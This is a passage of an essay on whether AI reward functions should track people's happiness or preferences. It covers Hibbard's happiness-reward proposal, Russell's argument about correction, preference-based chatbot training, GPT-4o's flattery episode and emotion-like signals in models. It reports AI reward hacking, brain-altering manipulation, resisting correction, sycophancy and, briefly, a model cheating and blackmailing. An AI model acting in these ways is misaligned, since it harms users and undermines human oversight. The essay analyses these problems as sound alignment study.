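Choice is the least plausible basis for welfare. If someone consciously made plans and carried them out, but nothing ever attracted or repelled her and she thought nothing mattered, it is hard to see how frustrating her plans would harm her. Heathwood argued in 2019 that welfare depends on desires that involve genuine attraction, and that a mere disposition to choose is not enough. Conversely, a conscious but almost completely paralysed patient can choose very little, but a great deal can still go well or badly for her.

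The other three have stronger claims. An animal that can suffer but forms no judgements about its life surely has something at stake. The same may be true of a person who has lost all capacity for pleasure and pain but still cares, in a considered way, about finishing her work. Luke Roelofs suggested in 2022 that such states all matter because each makes something seem better or worse to the person who has it. That may explain why they all count, but not how many minutes of craving the smoker's considered judgement outweighs.

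### Where evidence can help

Researchers can test the factual claims in these arguments. Evidence that medical graduates want prestige they don't expect to enjoy fits badly with Sidgwick's claim that people value things roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. He could still reply that the graduates would give up this preference if they reflected calmly. Brain scans might reveal a pattern common to all pleasures, but this would not settle the dispute between Heathwood and his critics, because the pattern could reflect either a shared feeling or a shared desire for the experience to continue.

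A better study of the experience machine would vary how much happier Boris would be inside it, from not at all to enormously. It would also randomly vary whether he had spent most of his life in the machine or in reality, and let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Researchers could then estimate how much pleasure people think contact with reality is worth, and how much of their preference comes from favoring the status quo. If people would still give up a lot of Boris's happiness to keep him in the real world, a hedonist would need to explain why so many were mistaken about what was good for him.

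## Should machines serve what people feel or what they prefer?

Hedonists and preference theorists can keep arguing about the experience machine, but engineers have to choose sooner, because a machine that learns from rewards needs a reward function. A machine meant to benefit people could be rewarded when they feel good or when they get what they want. Researchers have proposed both, and many chatbots now learn partly from records of which replies people prefer.

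### A machine rewarded for happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed giving machines far more intelligent than people one basic motive, love for all humans. To create this motive, engineers would first train a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build this ability into the reward function of a more capable machine, which would gain reward when people were happy and lose it when they were unhappy. The proposal is concerned with the feelings of the people the machine serves, and the machine need not feel the love itself.

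Hibbard warned against using average happiness as the only goal, because the machine could gain from the deaths of unhappy people. Suppose ten people have a happiness of 8 and two have a happiness of 2. The average is 7, and it rises to 8 if the two unhappy people die. In 2006 Hibbard suggested giving the dead the lowest possible score. If that score is 0 and the dead still count in the average, the two deaths lower it to about 6.7, so the machine has no reason to cause them.

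Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, had raised a different problem in a draft he circulated that year. He asked whether a machine rewarded for human smiles would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that such an intelligent machine would recognise human expressions better than any person does, so it would not mistake tiny pictures for real smiles.

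Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Magical Categories* that examples of smiles don't determine what else counts as a smile. A picture of four pixels, each black or white, can take 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, ways to sort those forms into smiles and everything else. Labeling eight of the forms still leaves 2⁸, or 256, ways to sort the rest. Real photographs allow vastly more ways of sorting, and the machine's design determines which one it learns. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story he could not confirm, about a program trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It worked perfectly on the researchers' photographs but failed on the army's, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

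Hibbard was right that a very intelligent machine could tell a smiley face from a happy person, and today's language models can explain the difference. But a machine can know the difference and still have a reward function that rewards it for both. Even a reward function that counted only human smiles would give the machine a reason to force people's faces into a permanent grin.

### Would a richer measure of happiness help?

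Robin Lee Powell, on the same mailing list, objected that Hibbard's machine would find people's pleasure centres and leave them on. A hedonist would think a galaxy of smiley faces worthless because it contains no pleasure, but would have to say that people were doing very well if stimulation really made them feel wonderful for the rest of their lives. The engineers would still need to be sure that they had found pleasure and not craving, since Berridge's rats ate eagerly under stimulation without seeming to enjoy the food.

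Hibbard answered that the machine should promote long-term life satisfaction, not drug-like ecstasy. People recognise this satisfaction in those who are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy good conversation. The machine would learn to recognise it as people do, and keep relearning as they changed. Powell was not persuaded, and said he would leave people's brains alone because he cared about what they said they wanted, whereas the machine would pursue only what made them happy.

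Whether the richer measure blocks the objection depends on why love and work earn reward. If they count only as signs of satisfaction, the machine can drop them once it finds an easier way to produce satisfaction. If they count for their own sake, happiness is no longer the machine's only goal. Hibbard then has to say how much each activity is worth and what the machine should do for someone who is content without love or work.

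A machine could also change life satisfaction directly. Suppose a woman's satisfaction score is 10 minus the gap between the life she wants and the life she has. The gap is 4, so she scores 6. To raise her score to 10, a machine could spend five years helping her find better work and make friends, or an afternoon altering her brain so that she wants nothing more than she has now.

Hibbard (2012) conceded this point in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, writing that a machine rewarded for people's long-term life satisfaction would modify them to make them easier to satisfy. His 2004 proposal that people's agreement should keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness doesn't help either, because the altered woman would agree that she was happy.

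This gives preference theorists only limited support, because the machine raised the woman's score by changing what she wanted. A machine built to satisfy whatever preferences she ended up with would have had the same reason to operate. One way to avoid this is to judge every possible future by the preferences people have now. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012), which replaced Hibbard's earlier proposal, describes a machine that learns about the world before it acts in it. *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019) explains that this machine would build a model of each living person and have these models rate possible futures from 0 to 1. The woman's present self would probably give the operation a low rating.

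Hibbard would apply a function that rises more and more slowly to each person's rating before adding the results, so that helping those who are worst off adds more to the total. With a square root, raising one person's rating from 0.04 to 0.16 adds 0.2 to the total, while raising another's from 0.64 to 0.76 adds only about 0.07. Hibbard calls this "a hack". A classical utilitarian counts equal gains in pleasure equally, and so would reject it if the ratings measured pleasure accurately.

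### Learning what people want

By 2019 Hibbard could point to a similar design by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposed that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them mainly from what people do.

Russell's argument in *If We Succeed* (2022) starts from the difficulty of writing down a goal. He points out that in stories where a genie grants three wishes, people use the third to undo the other two. A capable machine with a fixed goal would resist being corrected in this way, because being stopped would keep it from reaching the goal. A machine that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it.

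In 2017, Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues showed when that reason holds. Suppose a household robot finds a cheap holiday. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that its owner would love the trip, which would be worth 10, and a 40 per cent chance that she would hate it, worth −10. Booking without asking has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the robot asks, and she always knows what she would like, it books only if she would love the trip, so the expected value is 6.

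But if she judges correctly only with probability p, asking is worth

6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4,

which is greater than 2 only when p is above 0.6. People often mispredict how much they will enjoy things, so a robot that forecast her feelings better than she did could score more by not asking. Russell has an answer that doesn't depend on her forecasts being good, because he means preferences about whole futures. She may want to choose her own holidays, including some bad ones. If so, a trip the robot books without asking is worth less to her than the same trip when she chooses it.

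### From comparisons to scores

Chatbot developers use a much simpler method. A language model first learns to continue text. People then see two replies to the same request and pick the one they prefer. From many such choices, a second program learns to give each reply a score r, in such a way that

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Suppose a man asks whether his business plan is any good. Reply a is candid and scores 2, while reply b is vague and scores 1. The formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent, that people prefer a. Training works backwards from people's choices. If 73 out of 100 people pick a, the program adjusts the scores until a is about one point ahead. Only the difference matters, so scores of 7 and 6 would give the same probability. The developers then train the language model to produce replies that score highly, usually with a penalty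 for straying too far from its original behaviour. Some newer methods skip the separate scores and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons.

The formula is a special case of a model of choice discussed in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). In this model, the probability of choosing c is proportional to exp(βU(c)), where U is the expected utility of the choice and β is how reliably the person picks what is better for her. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost never makes a mistake. Changing the sign of both β and U leaves every probability the same. A person who usually picks what she prefers therefore behaves exactly like someone with the opposite preferences who usually picks what she likes least, and only an assumption about human nature rules out the second description.

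The scores also don't show how strongly people feel. All 100 people might slightly prefer the candid reply, with 27 choosing the other by mistake, or 73 might strongly prefer it while the other 27 find it cruel. The program learns the same one-point difference in both cases, so it can't provide the sum of pleasures and pains that a classical utilitarian wants.

### What a thumbs-up records

Many chatbots also let users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after a reply. The click could reflect several of the kinds of utility Kahneman and colleagues distinguished.

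| Signal | When a person gives it | What it mainly records |
|---|---|---|
| Coming back tomorrow | While deciding what to do | Decision utility |
| A rating of mood during the chat | While reading | Instant utility |
| Thumbs-up | Just after reading | Remembered utility of the chat, mixed with predicted utility of the advice |
| A follow-up survey | Weeks later | Remembered utility of the results, or satisfaction with life |

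Suppose a man shows a chatbot an angry email to his boss, and it tells him that he is brave to stand up for himself. He clicks thumbs-up, sends the email and loses his job. The click accurately recorded that he liked the reply, and perhaps that he expected the email to work, but it couldn't record what happened to him over the following month. Paid raters who compare replies to other people's questions are even further from the consequences. Developers also get no ratings from users who don't click.

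A preference theorist doesn't have to accept that the user's click shows what he preferred. He wanted to be treated fairly at work, and he approved of a reply that seemed likely to help. If he had known what would happen, he would probably have preferred a warning. So training on clicks can fail by the standards of both preference theory and hedonism.

### When the signals disagree

Social media companies had this problem before chatbots did. Twitter's ranking algorithm chose tweets largely by predicting what people would click on, share or reply to. In an audit conducted in early 2023 and published in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues showed about 800 users a mixture of tweets the algorithm picked for them and the latest tweets from accounts they followed. Of the political tweets the algorithm picked, 62 per cent expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the other political tweets. Users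 said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer those tweets when asked what they wanted to see.

Users in the audit slightly preferred the algorithm's choices when all tweets were included, so the audit doesn't show that people's clicks are generally worthless. Asking people what they want has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but users might have seen more tweets they already agreed with.

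In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered people. OpenAI said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and concluded that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in small trials had liked it.

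The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose each point of flattery adds 0.8 to a reply's score and each point of usefulness adds 1. A candid reply with 3 points of usefulness and no flattery scores 3, while a flattering reply with 2 points of each scores 3.6. Users then prefer the flattering reply about 65 per cent of the time, and training moves the model towards such replies. But OpenAI made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

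Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues isolated the effect of flattery better by having people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots that either took their side readily or did not. In two experiments with about 1,600 participants, those who got the agreeable version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again, so a developer who looked only at ratings would have picked the agreeable chatbot. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not how their relationships turned out.

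In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar pattern in 1.5 million real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for exchanges that might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for example by supplying a complete script for a difficult talk with a partner. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users approved of potentially distorting conversations more often than of others. Approval fell below average when people seemed to have acted on a script or on the chatbot's verdict about someone, and some of them expressed regret. People who seemed to have acted on false beliefs continued to approve. The researchers used an automated classifier that had only the text of the conversations, so they couldn't check what happened to anyone afterwards.

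How much time people spend with a chatbot doesn't show how well it serves them either. In a trial by MIT and OpenAI, published in March 2025, 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. People who used it for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how long to use it, and lonely people may have more to say to a chatbot. The trial also had no group that went without one, so it can't show whether using a chatbot made people lonelier on average.

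Developers have responded by writing principles that cover more than immediate approval. The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells it to weigh people's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid encouraging reliance that a person wouldn't endorse on reflection. It also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, tells models not to flatter users, and in October 2025 OpenAI added an instruction to support users' ties with other people. These documents combine hedonic, preference-based and other ideas of welfare without ranking them. Because they describe what the companies intend, they aren't evidence of how people fare.

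### Values that carry feeling

Some researchers think that a machine should learn what lies behind people's preferences. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that a preference is a black box, because it shows what a person picks but not why. In his example, children play a game in which they point at one of two trays of treats and receive the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with more treats, even though they know the rule. A machine that learned only from their choices would infer that they prefer fewer treats.

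Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that have become pleasant or unpleasant to think about because of past rewards. On his account, affect acts as a value function in reinforcement learning, which estimates future reward. Suppose seeing a snake is worth −10 to a woman, and each earlier step shrinks this by a tenth. The walk to the reptile house is then worth −9 and the zoo entrance −8.1, so she feels uneasy at the entrance, before she sees a snake. In people with phobias, this unease can spread until even an invitation to the zoo frightens them.

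A machine built on Sotala's theory would map a person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, then use the map to predict how she would rank outcomes. The machine should use her feelings to learn what she values, and then pursue those things. The theory is not hedonist, because a concept can keep its value after the original reward has gone. For example, a mother who has learned to treasure her son's happiness can value it for its own sake, even when she never hears about it.

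He also has a safeguard to stop the machine from rewriting people's minds. The machine would judge its plans by a person's values, so it would rule out altering her brain if she disapproved. But he would let it nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy if their existing values approve of the nudge. A woman might approve of 50 small nudges, one after another, and end up with values she would have rejected at the start. To prevent this, the machine would have to keep checking its plans against her original values, which would also stop her from changing her values for good reasons.

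Sotala acknowledges that the theory makes no new testable predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their considered desires. He focuses on what people like rather than what they merely want because liking seems closer to what matters to them, but he calls this a conjecture. The theory also assumes that the feelings attached to an idea are good evidence of a value, when they may come from prejudice or a single bad experience.

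### Reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a broader case against treating preferences as basic. They argue that people often construct a preference when they need one, by thinking about their reasons, and that some options resist comparison. Suppose a student can't decide between studying law and music. If a program gives them equal scores, adding a £100 scholarship to the law course should make law score higher, but the student would probably still be undecided, because her indecision doesn't mean she values the two equally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest models that allow for this, such as those that use a range instead of a single number. If law is worth 4 to 8 and music 5 to 7, and the scholarship adds 0.1 to both ends of law's range, neither option is clearly better.

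They conclude that a machine should follow standards that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. A good assistant would help with the email to the boss but mention the risk. This view explains what was wrong with the flattering version of GPT-4o without requiring a theory of welfare, since a good assistant doesn't use flattery to encourage people to do things that lose them their jobs. But people disagree about what a good assistant does, and the negotiation could settle on a standard that many users dislike. Li (2026) adds in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that such negotiations burden the groups concerned with explaining their values, and that the results may depend on whether a group has the institutions to take part.

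*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that machines use "thick models of value", which record why something matters to a person as well as how she ranks it. When someone puts her career before her relationships, her choices look the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to family pressure. A thick model would distinguish the two. A health assistant using such a model might learn that someone wants energy to enjoy her days, and stop suggesting unpleasant ways to live slightly longer.

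They also criticise written principles, because an instruction to care about "well-being" leaves the term open to the model's interpretation. Their approach would define more precisely what can count as a value, excluding addictions and passing fads. They admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical. Somebody also has to decide what to exclude. The approach is meant to include values that most people would recognise as legitimate, but a hermit or a devoted gambler may have considered reasons that most people don't share.

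In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) blame much of the problem on the field's reliance on economics. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and used preferences as a stand-in. They associate this approach with the view that there is only one basic value, which people can measure on a single scale. The papers do seem to have left an important term undefined, but Smart and colleagues chose them from work published between 2016 and 2024 that cited four well-known papers. Those four all used or studied training on human preferences, so preferences were likely to dominate the sample.

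Giving each outcome one number also doesn't commit anyone to valuing only one thing. The number assigned to a holiday may represent pleasure, friendship and a promise to a sister, as long as the person can rank the holidays that combine them. The case of the student who can't compare law with music is a better objection, because no single set of numbers describes her preferences.

Smart and colleagues also note that developers increasingly use other language models to judge replies. The reward then doesn't reflect any particular person's feelings or choices, although the judging model was trained on text written by many people.

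### Preferences that change with use

A machine that talks to someone every day can change what she wants. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe preferences as having layers, which run from momentary urges to practical goals, a sense of identity and lasting values. They think developers should measure and limit machines' influence on all these layers over time, instead of treating preferences as a fixed target.

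Suppose a woman gets 6 units of satisfaction from an evening of craft videos and 5 from an evening of political ones. Each political evening adds 0.5 to the satisfaction she gets from the next, while her satisfaction from crafts stays the same. Over ten evenings, she would get 60 units from crafts or 72.5 from politics (5 + 5.5 + … + 9.5). A program that maximised her satisfaction one evening at a time would show her crafts, while one that maximised her total over all ten would show her politics.

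By the end she might be glad she watched the political videos, though at the start she would have chosen crafts if she had thought only about that evening. If satisfaction means pleasure, a hedonist should approve of the videos, unless they harmed her later or made her worse company. A preference theorist has to decide whether her earlier or later preferences count. Kanwal and Tran would ask whether she endorses the change on reflection and whether the program manipulated her. That test seems sensible, but ten evenings of political videos may also have affected how she reflects. It would be better to ask her before the first evening and tell her how the program predicts her tastes will change.

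### Why let people decide?

Even so, it isn't obvious that a machine should stop serving preferences. Suppose a dying man chooses less morphine than he needs for comfort because he wants a clear head when his daughter visits. A machine that maximised his instant utility would increase the dose. Even if it correctly predicted that he would enjoy the visit less than he expects, many people would think the decision was his. Philosophers call a person's authority over her own life autonomy, and respecting it doesn't depend on the preference theory of welfare. A hedonist can think the man is making himself worse off and still think nobody should overrule him.

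There are also practical reasons to be cautious about machines that promote a particular idea of the good life. If that idea is mistaken, a chatbot could mislead millions of people in the same direction, whereas a friend would mislead only a few, who could ask somebody else. Preferences vary, so serving them leaves room for different ways of life and lets people learn from one another's results. A developer who claims to know what is good for users may also have a commercial incentive to conclude that they should use the product more.

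These arguments support letting people make informed decisions about their own lives. They give much less support to training on every click, because the man who approved of the flattering reply never decided he wanted a chatbot to flatter him. Respect for autonomy also limits how a machine may satisfy a preference. A machine that secretly talked people into wanting what it could easily provide would damage their autonomy even though it satisfied their preferences.

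A machine can use evidence about feelings without overruling anyone. If a man asks for help with a new exercise plan, it could remind him that his last plan made him miserable for three weeks, and then help with whatever he chooses. People can also tell a chatbot in advance how to treat their later reactions. A writer might ask it to point out every weak chapter, even if she gets annoyed. If she then gives an honest criticism a thumbs-down, that is evidence that the criticism hurt, but her earlier request is a better guide to what she wants. If she calmly says a week later that she now wants only encouragement, the chatbot should give that more weight than the thumbs-down.

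## Does a machine's own value function need something like emotion?

Whose welfare a machine should serve is a separate question from how it should judge its own progress. Engineers could train a machine to make people happy without giving it anything like happiness of its own, and they could build emotion-like signals into a machine whose only task is to win at chess.

### Sutskever's suggestion

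In the podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever* (Patel, 2025), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever recalled a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage and took hours to choose his socks, a case much like that of Damasio's patient EVR. Sutskever suggested that the human value function is "modulated by emotions in some important way", and that evolution built this in. He thought machine learning had no good counterpart, because value functions did not then play a prominent part in training models.

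Here too, the damage could have impaired the man's emotions and his decisions separately. Sutskever admitted that emotions can mislead people. Hunger, if it counts as an emotion, is a poor guide where food is plentiful. But he thought emotions work in so many situations because they are simple.

### Learning before the game ends

In the usual method, as Sutskever described it, a model takes thousands of steps towards an answer, and the developers then grade the answer and use that one grade to adjust every step. The model learns nothing until it has finished. A value function provides feedback sooner, just as a chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows she has made a mistake before the game ends.

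Temporal-difference learning is the standard way to do this. After moving from state s to state s′, the program calculates a prediction error δ and corrects its estimate of the earlier state:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here r is the reward it has just received, V is its value function, γ is the weight it gives to later rewards, and α is how far it moves its estimate each time.

Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, with γ at 1 and α at 0.25. It values its position at 0.6, loses a rook, and values the new position at 0.2. Then δ = 0 + 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the program lowers the value of the earlier position to 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. In another game, it moves from a different position, also valued at 0.6, to the one now valued at 0.5. This time δ is −0.1, and the value of the position it left falls to 0.575. Over many games, the program learns to avoid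 moves that lead to losing the rook, even several moves later.

Prediction errors also appear in Rutledge's equation for momentary happiness, but a chess program can calculate them without having a mood. Sutskever said that anything a machine can do with a value function it can do without one, only more slowly. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that when Patel asked how to build computers that learn as people do, Sutskever appealed to people's value function instead of answering. Sutskever told Patel that he had opinions about the underlying principle but could not discuss them freely.

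### Needs, moods and memories

Other researchers have proposed particular signals, such as homeostatic reward, which depends on how far the agent is from a state it needs to maintain. Suppose a robot works best with its battery at 80 per cent, and its reward is the reduction in its distance from that level. It gets a reward of 20 for charging from 30 to 50 per cent and a penalty of 20 for charging from 80 to 100 per cent, so it has no reason to stay plugged in past 80. A robot that got a fixed reward for every unit of charge would have a reason to drain its battery and fill it again.

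Wang (2025), in *Functional Emotion Modeling in Biomimetic Reinforcement Learning*, builds a similar limit into a theory with two utility functions. The primary function contains innate responses, such as pleasure at a sweet taste. The secondary function contains learned responses to things that predict the innate ones, such as the smell of a bakery. A pleasant innate response stops for a while once the agent has had enough, which is meant to keep the agent from collecting reward in ways that do it no good. A learned response fades if the expected reward keeps failing to arrive. Unpleasant responses last longer, so the agent has time to learn how to avoid the danger. Wang supports the design with equations and comparisons with animal psychology, but not with experiments.

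Mood could work as a running summary of recent surprises, as *Mood as Representation of Momentum* proposes. In a simple version, the agent updates its mood m after each prediction error by

m ← m + η(δ − m),

where η sets how quickly the mood changes. With η at 0.2, three pleasant surprises of 1 in a row raise a neutral mood to 0.2, then 0.36, then about 0.49. This is useful when good results tend to come together. An animal that finds more berries than it expected on three bushes can reasonably expect more on a fourth, because it is probably spring. But if a good mood also makes each result seem better than it was, the agent may mistake its own optimism for an improvement in the world.

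*Emotions in Artificial Intelligence* (Borotschnig, 2025) describes, as a thought experiment, a machine that attaches an emotional label to each event it remembers. When a new situation resembles an old one, the machine reuses the label and combines it with signals from its current needs. A delivery robot that once slipped on wet tiles would slow down on any shiny floor, though less so if its battery were nearly empty. Reusing the label would save the robot from simulating every possible route, but would also make it slow down on polished floors that aren't slippery.

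### Do dissatisfied agents learn faster?

Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, did run simulations. They wanted to know why people get used to good things and compare what they have with what they want, when both habits seem to make them unhappy. They gave simple learning agents the reward

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ),

where r is the reward from the task, Q is the value the agent already expected from its action, ρ is an aspiration level, and the w's are weights. An agent with only the first term learns from the task alone. The second term makes it judge a result against its expectations, and the third against its aspirations.

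The agents searched a 7 × 7 grid with walls for food, which was worth 1 at every step they spent on it. The researchers tried many weights and aspiration levels for each type of agent and reported the best. The table gives the average food reward over the agent's life, whatever f the agent itself used.

| World | Task only | Expectations only | Aspirations only | Expectations and aspirations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
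| Food stays in place | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after eating | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Aspirations help an agent explore. In a corridor of four squares with food in the last, an agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 gets a reward of −0.95 in each empty square, so it soon prefers squares it hasn't tried and quickly reaches the food. An agent that learns only from the task's reward gets 0 in every empty square and wanders at random.

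Modest satisfaction also helps when the food moves. With γ at 0.99, an agent that gets a reward of 1 at every step beside the food learns to value that square at 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The agent with aspirations gets 0.05 at each step and values the square at 5. When the food disappears, the second agent has much less to unlearn, and it gets a reward of −0.95 for each step in the empty square.

Too much dissatisfaction can harm an agent's performance. In a larger grid where food was harder to reach and each meal sent the agent elsewhere, agents with aspirations alone did worse than those that also had expectations (103 against 130). In a simplified version, where each meal sent the agent back to the start, one agent learned to assign such low value to the starting squares that it avoided eating. It took three steps to reach food that was one step away. Aspirations also didn't help when the options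 were nearly equal, and they left the agent permanently dissatisfied.

These results depend on what the agents were compared with. The ordinary agents explored mostly at random, but engineers have other ways to make an agent explore, such as a bonus for visiting new places. Dubey and colleagues tested one alternative, starting the agent with high estimates of every action's value, and found that it didn't fully account for the benefit of aspirations. They also chose the weights and aspiration level to suit each simulated world, which would be harder to do for a machine working in a city.

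### Enough paperclips

Opponent processes are a different way to limit what an agent does. In Richard Solomon and John Corbit's psychological theory, a pleasant event produces a short, strong feeling followed by a weaker but longer reaction against it. If the event happens again before the reaction fades, the reactions add up. Suppose a first paperclip is worth 5 to an office, and these reactions make each later one worth 1 less than the one before. Five clips are worth 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15, a sixth adds nothing, and each one after that lowers the total, which is back to zero by the eleventh. If the clips arrive over several days, the reactions have time to fade and the office can use more.

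*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry et al., 2025) applies a more detailed version to the story of a machine that turns the whole world into paperclips. In a simulated office of ten people that needed about one clip an hour, total utility was highest at 0.015 clips a minute and fell to zero at about 0.025. For an office that needed a single batch, the best number was five clips and the limit was about 12.

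The researchers adjusted one parameter until the best rate and batch size came out as they wanted, so the simulation shows only that such a curve can represent a limit that people already know. They had no measurements of how anyone feels about paperclips. Some other settings produced no upper limit. A limit on each machine could also fail if there were many machines, since a hundred machines each making a batch of five would give the office 500 clips.

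### What language models seem to prefer

Nobody has to build a utility function into a language model to find one that fits its answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They fitted each model's answers with

P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

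where μ is an option's average utility, σ² is how much that utility varies, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If two options have average utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick the better one 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted more capable models better. Across models, scores on a general knowledge test correlated at −0.77 with the error of the fit. Larger models were also less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Some of the preferences were disturbing, such as trading two lives in Norway for one in Tanzania. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in these models.

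That conclusion goes further than the method allows. The models had to answer "A" or "B", so they couldn't say that the lives mattered equally. The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would look indifferent between the outcomes even if it was only favoring that letter. Larger models may also be better at giving the answers that a consistent person would give. Mazeika and colleagues report that models usually picked the outcomes they had rated highest in open-ended questions too, which suggests that the ratings weren't pure noise, but this evidence still consists of answers to questions. A consistent ranking also doesn't require emotion, as economists found when they removed pleasure from the definition of utility.

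### Emotion inside a language model

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They then computed a pattern for each emotion by averaging the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average across emotions. The main difference among the patterns correlated with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are (0.81), and another difference correlated with ratings of how intense they are (0.66).

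The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user claimed to feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, the pattern for "terrified" was stronger for a dose of 8,000 milligrams than for 1,000.

To test whether the patterns affected choices, the researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, then used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" pattern tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). The researchers then added one of the patterns to the model's internal activity as it read half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had picked an activity over another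 half the time, it would now pick it about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" added and 15 per cent with "hostile".

This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the pattern themselves. But adding "hostile" to the words "format data into tables" may change how the model interprets the activity rather than how it evaluates it, and we can't tell which from the change in scores alone. Sofroniew and colleagues also accept that a simple analysis of the emotion words might reveal a similar arrangement of pleasantness and intensity, and that their method would work for many concepts besides emotions.

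*The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) reports a similar arrangement in another system, and calls an emotion pattern functional if adding it changes behaviour. This criterion is weak, because adding a pattern for "French" would presumably change behaviour too, by making the model write in French. To function as an emotion, a pattern should also respond to how things are going for the agent and change the agent's priorities accordingly.

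Sofroniew and colleagues found some evidence of this. They report that the patterns influence how often the model cheats on tasks, blackmails people or flatters them. But they found nothing like a lasting mood. The patterns followed the emotion relevant to the current phrase, whether it belonged to the user, a character or the chatbot. Their detector for a speaker's continuing emotional state worked on test dialogues, but in ordinary documents it picked out passages with little emotional content. When somebody's earlier emotion becomes relevant, the model may instead retrieve it from the preceding text. Luo Lab's *How emotions affect LLMs* calls it debatable whether such computations can teach us about those in brains.

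### Function without feeling

None of this research shows that a machine feels anything. Dubey and colleagues call the number f "happiness", and Sofroniew and colleagues state that their findings do not imply subjective experience. Borotschnig thinks a machine could have all the functions of emotion without experience, and calls such a machine an affective zombie. He offers his own design as an example because it is so simple.

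If agents like these did feel their rewards, a classical utilitarian would have to count the feelings. In the simulations, the agents that found the most food were moderately unhappy along the way. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would get a reward of 0.1 in every empty square and would probably never find the food, but it would be content. A designer who cared only about the task would choose the unhappier agent. Borotschnig would count a machine's welfare only if the machine were aware of its own emotional states. Most hedonists would set a less strict condition, since they would normally count an animal's pain whether or not the animal could reflect on it.

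### Better aligned, or only better at learning?

Dubey and colleagues judged every agent by how much food it found. Expectations and aspirations helped the agents reach a goal the researchers chose, and would presumably have helped them reach a worse one. If the reward had been clicks on flattering replies, an agent with high aspirations might have learned to flatter sooner. Sutskever's value function also makes learning more efficient whatever the machine is learning to do.

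Limits such as satiation and opponent processes could more plausibly make machines safer, because they weaken a machine's reason to pursue one thing without end. But the limit has to depend on people's needs. A robot that stops when its own battery is full may still have used electricity that a hospital needed. Henry and colleagues try to solve this by basing the curve on how people would feel about the paperclips, so the machine needs only a good model of people's feelings, not feelings of its own.

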